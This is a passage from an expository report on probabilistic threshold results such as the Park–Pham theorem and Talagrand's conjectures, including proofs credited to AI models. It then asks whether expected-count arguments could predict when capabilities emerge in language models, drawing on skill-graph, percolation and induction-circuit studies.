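Fang and Wang add U to the ordinary cover, at a cost of q^|U|, and delete from H every member that contains U. The sets of λ that contain U can then be dropped, because they cannot cover any of the remaining members. If the dropped sets made up 10% of the weighted cost, then the cost of U is at most 0.1·B.

Repeating this step can reduce the weighted cost from Z to any smaller ε by selecting cores of total cost at most B·(1 + ln(Z/ε)). A smaller B allows a larger reduction for the same bound on the total cost of the cores. Fang and Wang therefore work in rounds, and the low-cost weighted cover that remains after each round becomes the η of the next.

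| Rounds completed | Weighted cost is at most | Budget for cores in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 0.0008 | 1/32 |
| 2 | 8 × 10^(−21) | 1/64 |
| 3 | 10^(−9 × 10^17), roughly | 1/128 |

The budgets sum to less than 1/8. Once the weighted cost is below about 1/(32|X|), random selection of the kind described for large sets can handle the remaining sets, even if they are small. Two rounds are enough for any X with up to 4 × 10^18 elements.

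Each round lowers the density by q, because the weight of a core depends on the gap between the densities of the two weighted covers. The rounds together can lower the density by only a fixed fraction of p, so q has to be p divided by a multiple of the number of rounds, and this division introduces the iterated logarithm.

GPT-6 developed the proof under the authors' guidance. Fang and Wang had suggested looking for a deeper version of the sunflower argument of Alweiss and colleagues, and they worked with GPT-6 to develop it into core extraction. Fang supplied several candidate probabilities for selecting cores, and GPT-6 refined them into the final argument, which the authors checked. GPT-6 alone produced the original proofs of the refinements, including the one with ℓ(F). Park used AI only to revise the text of the September paper.

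### The full conjecture

OpenAI proved Talagrand's conjecture in a manuscript titled *Integral and fractional expectation thresholds are equivalent*. It is dated September 23, 2026, two days before the first version of Fang and Wang's note, but OpenAI released the manuscript only in October. Fang and Wang now describe their bound as superseded and keep the note for historical reference.

The table lists the general bounds on q_f/q, up to constant factors. The last column gives their values for perfect matchings between two sets of 1,000 vertices, where |X| is a million, ℓ is 1,000 and q is about 0.0027.

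| Year | Proved by | q_f/q is at most of order | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Park and Pham | log ℓ | 6.9 |
| 2024 | Pham, with Fischer and Person | log log \|X\| | 2.6 |
| September 2026 | Park | log log(1/q) | 1.8 |
| September 2026 | Fang and Wang | log₂* ℓ | 4 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 1 | 1 |

The iterated logarithm grows more slowly than the other non-constant bounds, but at this size it is still larger than the double logarithms. For perfect matchings, the comparison was never in doubt, since q and q_f differ by less than half a percent.

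The proof belongs to the same release as the result on the second Kahn–Kalai conjecture. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists it under "Talagrand's expectation thresholds, discrete convexity, and graph decompositions". Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe the release as 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. According to their summary, the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27%. A complete Lean proof accompanies 42% of the results. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten results. Within four days of the release, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

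### Two routes to the same theorem

The Park–Pham theorem now also follows from the fractional theorem of 2019:

p_c(F) ≤ K · q_f(F) · log ℓ(F) ≤ K · L · q(F) · log ℓ(F).

As a way of proving the Kahn–Kalai conjecture, this route came four years late.

By duality, every property F has a 2q_f(F)-spread measure on its minimal members, and the comparison between fractional and whole covers implies that this measure is also 2L·q(F)-spread. Before October 2026, people using the fractional theorem could not be sure that a measure of the right order existed. Such a measure is now known to exist, although the theorem may not provide a way to find it.

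The comparison does not settle the second Kahn–Kalai conjecture, which concerns the possibly smaller quantity p_E(H). The definition of p_E(H) allows only covers by all copies of a single subgraph of H, and rounding a weighted cover need not produce such a cover.

### Discrete convexity

Talagrand became interested in covers of small total weight through a problem in geometry. Suppose a Gaussian random point in high-dimensional space is likely to land in some set, and the set is added to itself a fixed number of times. Talagrand conjectured that the result must contain a large convex set, no matter how irregular the original set is or how high the dimension. He told Scientific American that the conjecture was "just a shot in the dark", and had offered $2,000 for a solution to it and a related problem. Hua, Song and Tudose proved the conjecture in 2026.

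In the discrete version, a family A of subsets of X replaces the set of points, and unions replace sums. Suppose a p-random set belongs to A with probability at least 3/4. Some sets may not be contained in any union of m members of A. The *discrete convexity conjecture* is that, for some fixed m, these sets always have a low-weight cover at density p, or at a constant fraction of p in the version that Park uses.

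One member of A is not enough, again because of the coupon-collector effect. In the example with 1,000 blocks, let A consist of the sets that miss at least one block. At p = 0.05, a random set belongs to A with probability 99.7%. The exceptional sets for m = 1 are those that hit every block, and they have no cover of cost at most 1/2 even at p = 0.01. With m = 2 there are no exceptional sets, because the complements of the first and second blocks both belong to A and their union is X.

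Let F be an increasing property, and let A be the family of sets without it. A set is exceptional for m = 2 exactly when every two-colouring of its elements gives at least one colour class with property F. If F is the property of containing a triangle, the exceptional graphs include every graph with six mutually adjacent vertices. If F is the property of containing a perfect matching, no graph on four or more vertices is exceptional, because colouring the edges at one vertex blue and all the others red leaves no perfect matching in either colour.

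For m = 2, the conjecture says that the exceptional sets have a cover of small total weight at a constant fraction of p_c(F). The Park–Pham theorem gives such a cover for F itself at p_c(F) divided by a logarithm. The conjecture therefore implies that replacing F with the stronger two-colour property removes the logarithm. Ascoli, He, Park and Talagrand reformulated the conjecture in terms of such thresholds and proved it for certain graph-containment properties.

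### Li's fractional theorem

In *On p-Spread Measures*, Li (2026) proved the fractional version of the discrete convexity conjecture with m = 2. If a p-random set belongs to A with probability greater than 1/2, then no p-spread measure is supported on the exceptional sets. By duality, these sets have a weighted cover of cost at most 1/2 at p/2. The OpenAI theorem turns this into an ordinary cover at p/(2L), which proves the original conjecture. Park's comparison alone would leave a factor of log log(1/p).

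The idea of the proof is easiest to see at p = 1/2, where all subsets of X are equally likely. Let S be an exceptional set and Y a member of A. Form a new set from Y by removing the elements of S that it contains and adding those it lacks. Together, Y and the new set cover S, so the new set cannot belong to A. This pairs each member of A with a different set outside A, so A contains at most half of all subsets.

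For small p this no longer works, because flipping S would turn a typical sparse set into an unusually large one. Li instead assigns a number to each pair of sets Y and Z. It is a product with one factor for each element of S:

| The element of S lies in | Factor |
|---|---|
| neither set | 0 |
| exactly one of them | 1/p |
| both | (2p − 1)/p² |

If Y and Z both belong to A, their union misses some element of S, so the product is zero. But for two independent p-random sets, each factor averages 1.

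Let a be the probability that a p-random set belongs to A. If the product were always equal to 1, its average contribution from pairs inside A would be a². The actual contribution is zero, so the fluctuations of the product must cancel a² completely. Li splits these fluctuations into one part for each nonempty group I of elements. The part for I has a coefficient of size ((1 − p)/p)^|I| times the probability that S contains I. If S comes from a p-spread measure, that probability is at most p^|I|, and the powers of p cancel. The fluctuations can then lower the average by at most (1 − p) times the variance a(1 − a), which gives

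a² ≤ (1 − p)·a(1 − a), and therefore a ≤ (1 − p)/(2 − p) < 1/2.

Li discussed the problem with GPT-5.6 throughout August 2026, often steering it away from approaches that looked unpromising. An agent named "Random coupling" eventually suggested this proof. Li notes that the proof resembles earlier spectral arguments about families of graphs in which every two share a triangle. In the geometric problem, adding two copies of the set is not enough, so the discrete fractional version is easier in this respect.

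### Conjecture 9.1

Talagrand's 2010 paper also contained stronger conjectures meant to avoid unions. They concern *thinning*, keeping each element of a random set independently with some fixed probability. *A Note on a Result of Chen Li* (2026), also by Fang and Wang, proves one of them, that if a spread random set is thinned to about half its elements, the rest fits inside a p-random set whose density is at most a constant multiple of the spread.

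In the block example, a random choice of one point per block is 0.01-spread. After thinning by half, it can be placed inside a random set of density 0.0099, since such a set hits about 63% of the blocks and the thinned choice uses only half of them. Fitting the whole choice into a random set with probability 1/2 requires a density of 0.07. Tran's coupling conjecture keeps the whole spread set and compensates by first adding independent random elements.

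Park and Talagrand (2026), in *AI's solution of Conjecture 9.1*, present a stronger inequality. Let A be a family that contains every subset of each of its members. For a set J, let θ(J) be the probability that a random half of J belongs to A, where a coin flip decides whether each element stays. If J comes from a p/(1 − p)-spread measure, then

log μ_p(A) ≤ the average of log θ(J),

where μ_p(A) is the probability that a p-random set belongs to A. So the geometric mean of θ(J) is at least μ_p(A). Fang and Wang's result gives the same bound for the ordinary mean, which is never smaller than the geometric one. The theorem also covers keeping probabilities other than 1/2, with a different spread condition.

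Li's theorem follows quickly. If μ_p(A) is greater than 1/2, then θ(J) is greater than 1/2 for some J that the measure can produce. When coin flips split this J into two parts, each part belongs to A with probability greater than 1/2. Both therefore belong to A with positive probability, so J is a union of two members of A. This means no such spread measure is supported on the exceptional sets.

The proof of the inequality extends the indicator of A, which is 1 on members of A and 0 on other sets, to a polynomial in |X| real variables that is linear in each of them. If all variables equal p, the polynomial equals μ_p(A). For a fixed J, each variable outside J stays at p, and each variable in J is independently set to 1 or 2p − 1, each with probability 1/2. The variables in J then have mean p, so the polynomial's expected value is still μ_p(A) because it is linear in each variable.

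Park and Talagrand call the next step "extraordinarily clever". If the elements whose variables are 1 form a set outside A, then every set containing them is also outside A, so the remaining polynomial is zero whenever its variables are all 0 or 1. Since it is linear in each variable, it is zero for all other values too. The random value is therefore nonzero with probability at most θ(J).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the square of the average is at most this probability times the average of the square. The spread condition implies that the average of the square, taken over J as well, is at most μ_p(A). Taking logarithms and averaging over J gives the theorem.

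Park and Talagrand credit the proof entirely to GPT-6 Astra, which had received Li's paper beforehand. They write that "none of the authors claim any credit" for the proofs. They say they wrote the note as a service to other researchers and do not intend to publish it in a journal.

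## Can counting predict where an AI capability appears?

Small language models lack many abilities that larger ones have. The scale at which an ability first appears resembles a threshold, so one might hope to predict it with expected counts. How abruptly the ability appears is a separate question, as it is for properties of random graphs.

No one appears to have published an application of Park and Pham's theorem to an AI system. To apply it, one would take X to be a set of components that a model may acquire in training, such as elementary skills. F would contain the sets of components that are enough for the capability, and p would be the chance that a model acquires any given component in a training run of a given size. The threshold would be the p at which half of all training runs produce the capability. The nearest attempts use related mathematics, mainly random graphs and first-moment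 counts.

### Random skill graphs

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) draw a graph that connects each piece of text to the skills a reader needs to understand it. They assume that every text needs k skills, drawn at random, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood it. They also assume that a model's errors on these questions track its excess loss, the part of its prediction error not caused by the unpredictability of language itself.

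Suppose a model makes mistakes on 5% of the texts. If the mistakes fell evenly, every skill would have an error rate of about 5%. But the model trained on part of the same data, so its mistakes may cluster on particular skills in ways nobody can specify. Arora and Goyal therefore consider every possible set of texts of that size together with every possible set of skills. They count the pairs in which the texts use those skills far too often, and show that the expected number of such pairs is exponentially small, so there are probably none. With k = 8, their formula guarantees that at least 80% of the skills have an error rate of at most about 17%.

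This argument applies the first-moment method to a widespread failure instead of a desired structure. The small expected count makes such a failure unlikely, so most skills probably work fairly well.

Arora and Goyal study combinations of skills by joining the texts in pairs. A joined pair contains a mistake up to twice as often as a single text, but it also exercises pairs of skills. Halving the loss therefore gives pairs of skills the same guarantee that single skills had. According to a widely used scaling law, a tenfold increase in parameters and training data roughly halves the excess loss. Compared with single skills, the same guarantee should then require about ten times the parameters and training data for pairs, a hundred times for groups of four, and a thousand times for groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are more than 10^27 groups of eight, so a model could not have seen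 most of them in training.

The tenfold rule follows from the theory, given a scaling law that other researchers had already fitted to trained models. Arora and Goyal show a chatbot combining several skills in a few lines of text, but they do not test the rule. The rule also predicts only how the scale needed for pairs of skills compares with the scale needed for single skills, not the scale at which either appears.

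Two papers from 2024 use a probability of learning. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* assumes that a learner acquires each skill independently with the same probability, and studies when the learned skills form a giant connected component. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* links pairs of skills at random, with a probability derived from the model's size. A model succeeds at a task if paths connect all the skills the task requires, and its accuracy jumps at a particular model size. In both papers, the probability comes from the theory, not from measurements of trained networks.

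### Percolation in an invented language

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial language. The language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes, and a sentence may describe an entity only with properties from that entity's class. The training data include only some of the valid combinations. The network learned the grammar within about 100 training steps, but began to generalise to unseen descriptions only after about 10,000.

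Lubana and colleagues explain this delay with *percolation*, the study of when random links form a large cluster. They link an entity to a property if the two occur together in the data. A network might infer that an unseen combination is valid if a chain of links connects the entity to the property. A large cluster forms once the number of links is around the square root of the number of possible pairs. In a class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 links out of a possible 162,000.

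More training reveals more combinations, so the number of steps before the transition should grow as the square root of the number of properties. Four times as many properties should require twice as many steps. Rescaling the steps this way did line up the curves for how often the network chose valid descriptions. The exponent 1/2 came from the theory, although Lubana and colleagues built the theory to explain a delay they had already seen in these experiments. They do not predict the constant of proportionality, so the theory gives how the transition shifts with the number of properties but not the step at which it occurs.

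A second task, putting scrambled sentences back in order, did not follow the square-root law. For descriptive sentences, the number of steps before the transition grew as the 3/2 power of the number of properties, so four times as many properties meant eight times as many steps. Lubana and colleagues found this exponent afterwards and have no explanation for it. When they doubled the number of entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2.

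First-moment counting would also find the right order of magnitude for the threshold at which a large cluster forms. In a random graph on n vertices, such a cluster contains a tree on a fixed fraction of the vertices. The expected number of these trees is tiny when the edge probability p is below 1/(en), and the true threshold is 1/n. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents percolation as one of several solvable models of how capabilities appear, with learned regularities as the vertices.

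The connectivity of the data limits what a network can infer, but does not determine what it has learned at a given moment. Ma (2026), in *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States*, trained transformers to compute running parities of 11-bit strings, meaning whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. There are only 2,048 such strings, so Ma could check the learned function on all of them. Adding data always made the graph of constraints more connected, but small additions made the learned function less orderly, and only larger ones moved it towards the correct rule. On a fixed dataset, 24 of 30 networks moved away from a function they had already learned, and Ma later saw 20 of them recover.

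### Predicting the moment of arrival

The clearest advance prediction so far concerns the timing of a capability within a training run. In *The Kinetics of Training*, the independent researcher Dong (2026) studied the *induction circuit*, which a language model uses to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The circuit combines attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier words to use. At each word, one head retrieves the word before it, and another uses that output to find what followed the current word when it last appeared.

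Dong proposes that a circuit appears when its last missing parts align in a single chance event. If so, the training step at which the whole circuit appears should be a fixed multiple of the step at which the preceding-word head appears. Dong estimated this multiple as 1.241 from five models in the public Pythia family and then held it fixed. The predictions for six other Pythia models were all within the 25% margin that Dong had set beforehand, with a median error of 5%. OLMo-1B, a model from a different family, had a ratio of 1.244.

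These predictions are based on a component that has already appeared, and they concern one circuit in models of up to about a billion parameters. They do not involve counting sufficient sets, and they do not establish the exact form of Dong's law. Exponential, power-law and straight-line curves fit almost equally well for the circuits of two to four parts that Dong measured directly.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten Pythia training runs that differed only in their random starting values, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs learned to continue a repeated sequence at widely varying steps. Some of the smaller models never learned to, but all the runs at 160 and 410 million parameters did. These results are compatible with the Pythia predictions, though Dong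 presents those predictions as a counterexample to the idea that timing is random. If the preceding-word head appears at a random time, nobody can predict before training when the circuit will form, but one can predict it once that head has appeared.

Random variation between runs also fits the definition of a threshold as the point of even odds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that a sudden jump with scale can come from a gradual change in the share of runs that succeed. They found that the same task can improve smoothly or abruptly depending on which random seeds are compared.

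Other work fits thresholds to existing results. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* describes 12 capabilities with S-shaped curves and finds that the fitted thresholds depend strongly on the complexity of the data. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which would fit a model family's confidence in the correct answer below the threshold, extrapolate the scale at which its score should jump, and compare this with the observed jump. This would predict where a capability appears, but by extrapolating a curve rather than by counting.

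### What the theorem would need

The theorem applies to increasing properties, so acquiring another component must never remove the capability. This is plausible for a capability that needs several parts to work together. Across seven capabilities in Pythia models, Dong found that disabling one part left a median of 17% of the capability, while disabling an unrelated attention head left all of it. But new components can interfere with old ones. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) cites U-shaped and inverted-U patterns, in which performance falls over some range of model sizes. A capability that follows such a pattern may have even odds of being present at more than one model size.

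A capability that disappears during training does not necessarily break the condition. In one of Dong's small transformers, a finished circuit dissolved within 200 steps after Dong removed the relevant examples from the training data. The network then had fewer components, and an increasing property can fail when components disappear. Ma's result is a bigger problem if the components are the constraints in the data. Ma's networks lost and regained the rule while the constraints stayed the same, so the constraints alone do not determine whether a network has the capability.

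The theorem also assumes that components arrive independently, each with the same probability p. A single p is unrealistic. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn discrete skills in order of how often they occur, and *Position* (2025) describes their test problem, in which those frequencies follow a power law. Rare skills would then have a much smaller p than common ones. Unequal probabilities alone would not make the theorem inapplicable, because Bryan Park and Vondrák's version allows each element its own probability.

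The assumption of independence is harder to drop. Dong tested it by training small networks on some parts of a circuit first. With three parts still missing, circuits of three, four and five parts took a median of 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps to complete. These times are consistent with the parts aligning independently, in which case only the number of missing parts should matter. However, parts compete for space in a small network. Reducing the network's width from 256 to 64 increased the time for a two-part circuit from 300 steps to 2,000. The stages of learning are also linked, since a run that is slow at one stage tends to be slow at the next.

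One would then need a list of the sufficient sets. Arora and Goyal avoid this by proving a statement about most skills without identifying which ones, but answering a question about a particular capability requires the list. Researchers usually find the relevant components only after the capability has appeared. Baherwani and colleagues compared the first saved version of a model that solved a task with the version just before it. Copying the attention patterns of at most 16 heads from the later version into the earlier one recovered most of the difference.

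The designer of a task may overlook a solution. In one of Dong's tasks, the network had to add up several earlier numbers. When the sum had three or more terms, the network learned a shortcut that needed only two pieces of information, however long the sum was. Extrapolating from the intended solution would have predicted around 300,000 steps for the six-term task, but the network took 962.

Finally, someone would have to measure how p depends on the scale of training, for example by training many copies of a model at each size and recording how many acquire each component. Baherwani and colleagues could do this kind of comparison with small public models, but repeating the largest training runs ten times would be extremely expensive.

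Scale alone would not determine p anyway, because the mixture of training data matters too. Dong varied the share of repeated passages in the training data of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. The induction circuit formed in none of 12 runs with a share of 26% or less, but in four of five runs at 28%. Larger batches did not make up for too small a share.

### A thousand recipes

Even if all these conditions held, the theorem would often give only a partial answer. In an example invented for this report, a capability has 1,000 recipes, each needing ten skills that no other recipe uses. A hypothetical model has each of the 10,000 skills independently with probability p, and it has the capability if it has all ten skills of at least one recipe.

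The expected number of complete recipes is 1,000·p^10, which reaches 1/2 at p ≈ 0.468. The recipes have no skills in common, so any cover needs a separate set for each recipe, and no cover gives a better lower bound. The probability that at least one recipe is complete is 1 − (1 − p^10)^1000, which equals 1/2 at p ≈ 0.483. The counting estimate is therefore only about 3% too low.

Suppose that all 1,000 recipes share one skill and have nine skills each of their own. The expected number of complete recipes is the same, so counting recipes still gives 0.468. But the shared skill is a cover by itself and is present with probability p, which raises the lower bound to 0.5. The probability of having the capability is p·(1 − (1 − p^9)^1000), which equals 1/2 at p ≈ 0.525.

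| | Separate recipes | One shared skill |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from counting recipes | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| Best lower bound, q | 0.468 | 0.5 |
| True midpoint | 0.483 | 0.525 |
| Upper bound with Bell's constant, 8q·log₂(2ℓ) | 16 | 17 |

The lower bounds are informative, but the upper bounds are useless because they exceed 1, and no probability can. A better constant would not help, because even q·ln ℓ, roughly the smallest general bound that the block example allows, is 1.08 for the separate recipes. Bryan Park and Vondrák's bound cannot exceed 1, but here it is 0.99999, so it excludes almost nothing.

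The theorem gives a useful upper bound only when q is small. With ten skills per recipe, Bryan Park and Vondrák's bound falls below 1/2 only if q is below about 0.038. If the recipes have no skills in common, it would take more than 80 trillion of them to make q that small. For perfect matchings in large random graphs, q is of order 1/n, which is well below 0.038. But a capability with a modest number of moderately long recipes appears only when a model is likely to have a large share of the skills, and in that range the upper bound adds almost nothing to the fact that p is at most 1.

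### Bottlenecks and overlooked routes

The lower bound is most useful when there is a bottleneck, a component that every route to the capability requires. If 10% of training runs at some size acquire that component, at most 10% can have the capability. To use this argument, one only has to measure how often runs acquire the component and know that the capability is impossible without it. The argument does not require independence, a common p or a complete list of recipes.

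Counts based on larger sets are less reliable because they assume that the skills in each set arrive independently. Suppose the ten skills in each of the separate recipes always arrive together. A recipe is then complete with probability p instead of p^10, and the midpoint falls from 0.483 to about 0.0007. Counting with p^10 would wrongly make the capability look almost impossible at that density.

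There is some evidence that language models have useful bottlenecks. In all 15 combinations of model and task that Dong compared, the induction mechanism appeared before the behaviour that depends on it. Dong also measured attention to the preceding word at step 512, 0.36% of the way through training, when the induction circuit was still undetectable. This measurement was enough to predict when the circuit would appear in the six held-out models, with a median error of 12.8%.

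The strongest objection is that nobody knows all the ways a network could implement a capability. By contrast, every perfect matching must, by definition, use an edge at each vertex. Disabling part of a trained network shows only that its current circuit needs that part, and another network may implement the capability differently. One of Dong's own causal tests was inconclusive because the preceding-word component was redundant.

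If a route is missing from the list, the capability can appear earlier than the supposed lower bound. This is the worse kind of error for anyone relying on the bound to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In the example with 1,000 separate recipes, one overlooked shortcut that needs only two other skills lowers the true midpoint to about 0.463, which is below the lower bound of 0.468 calculated from the incomplete list.
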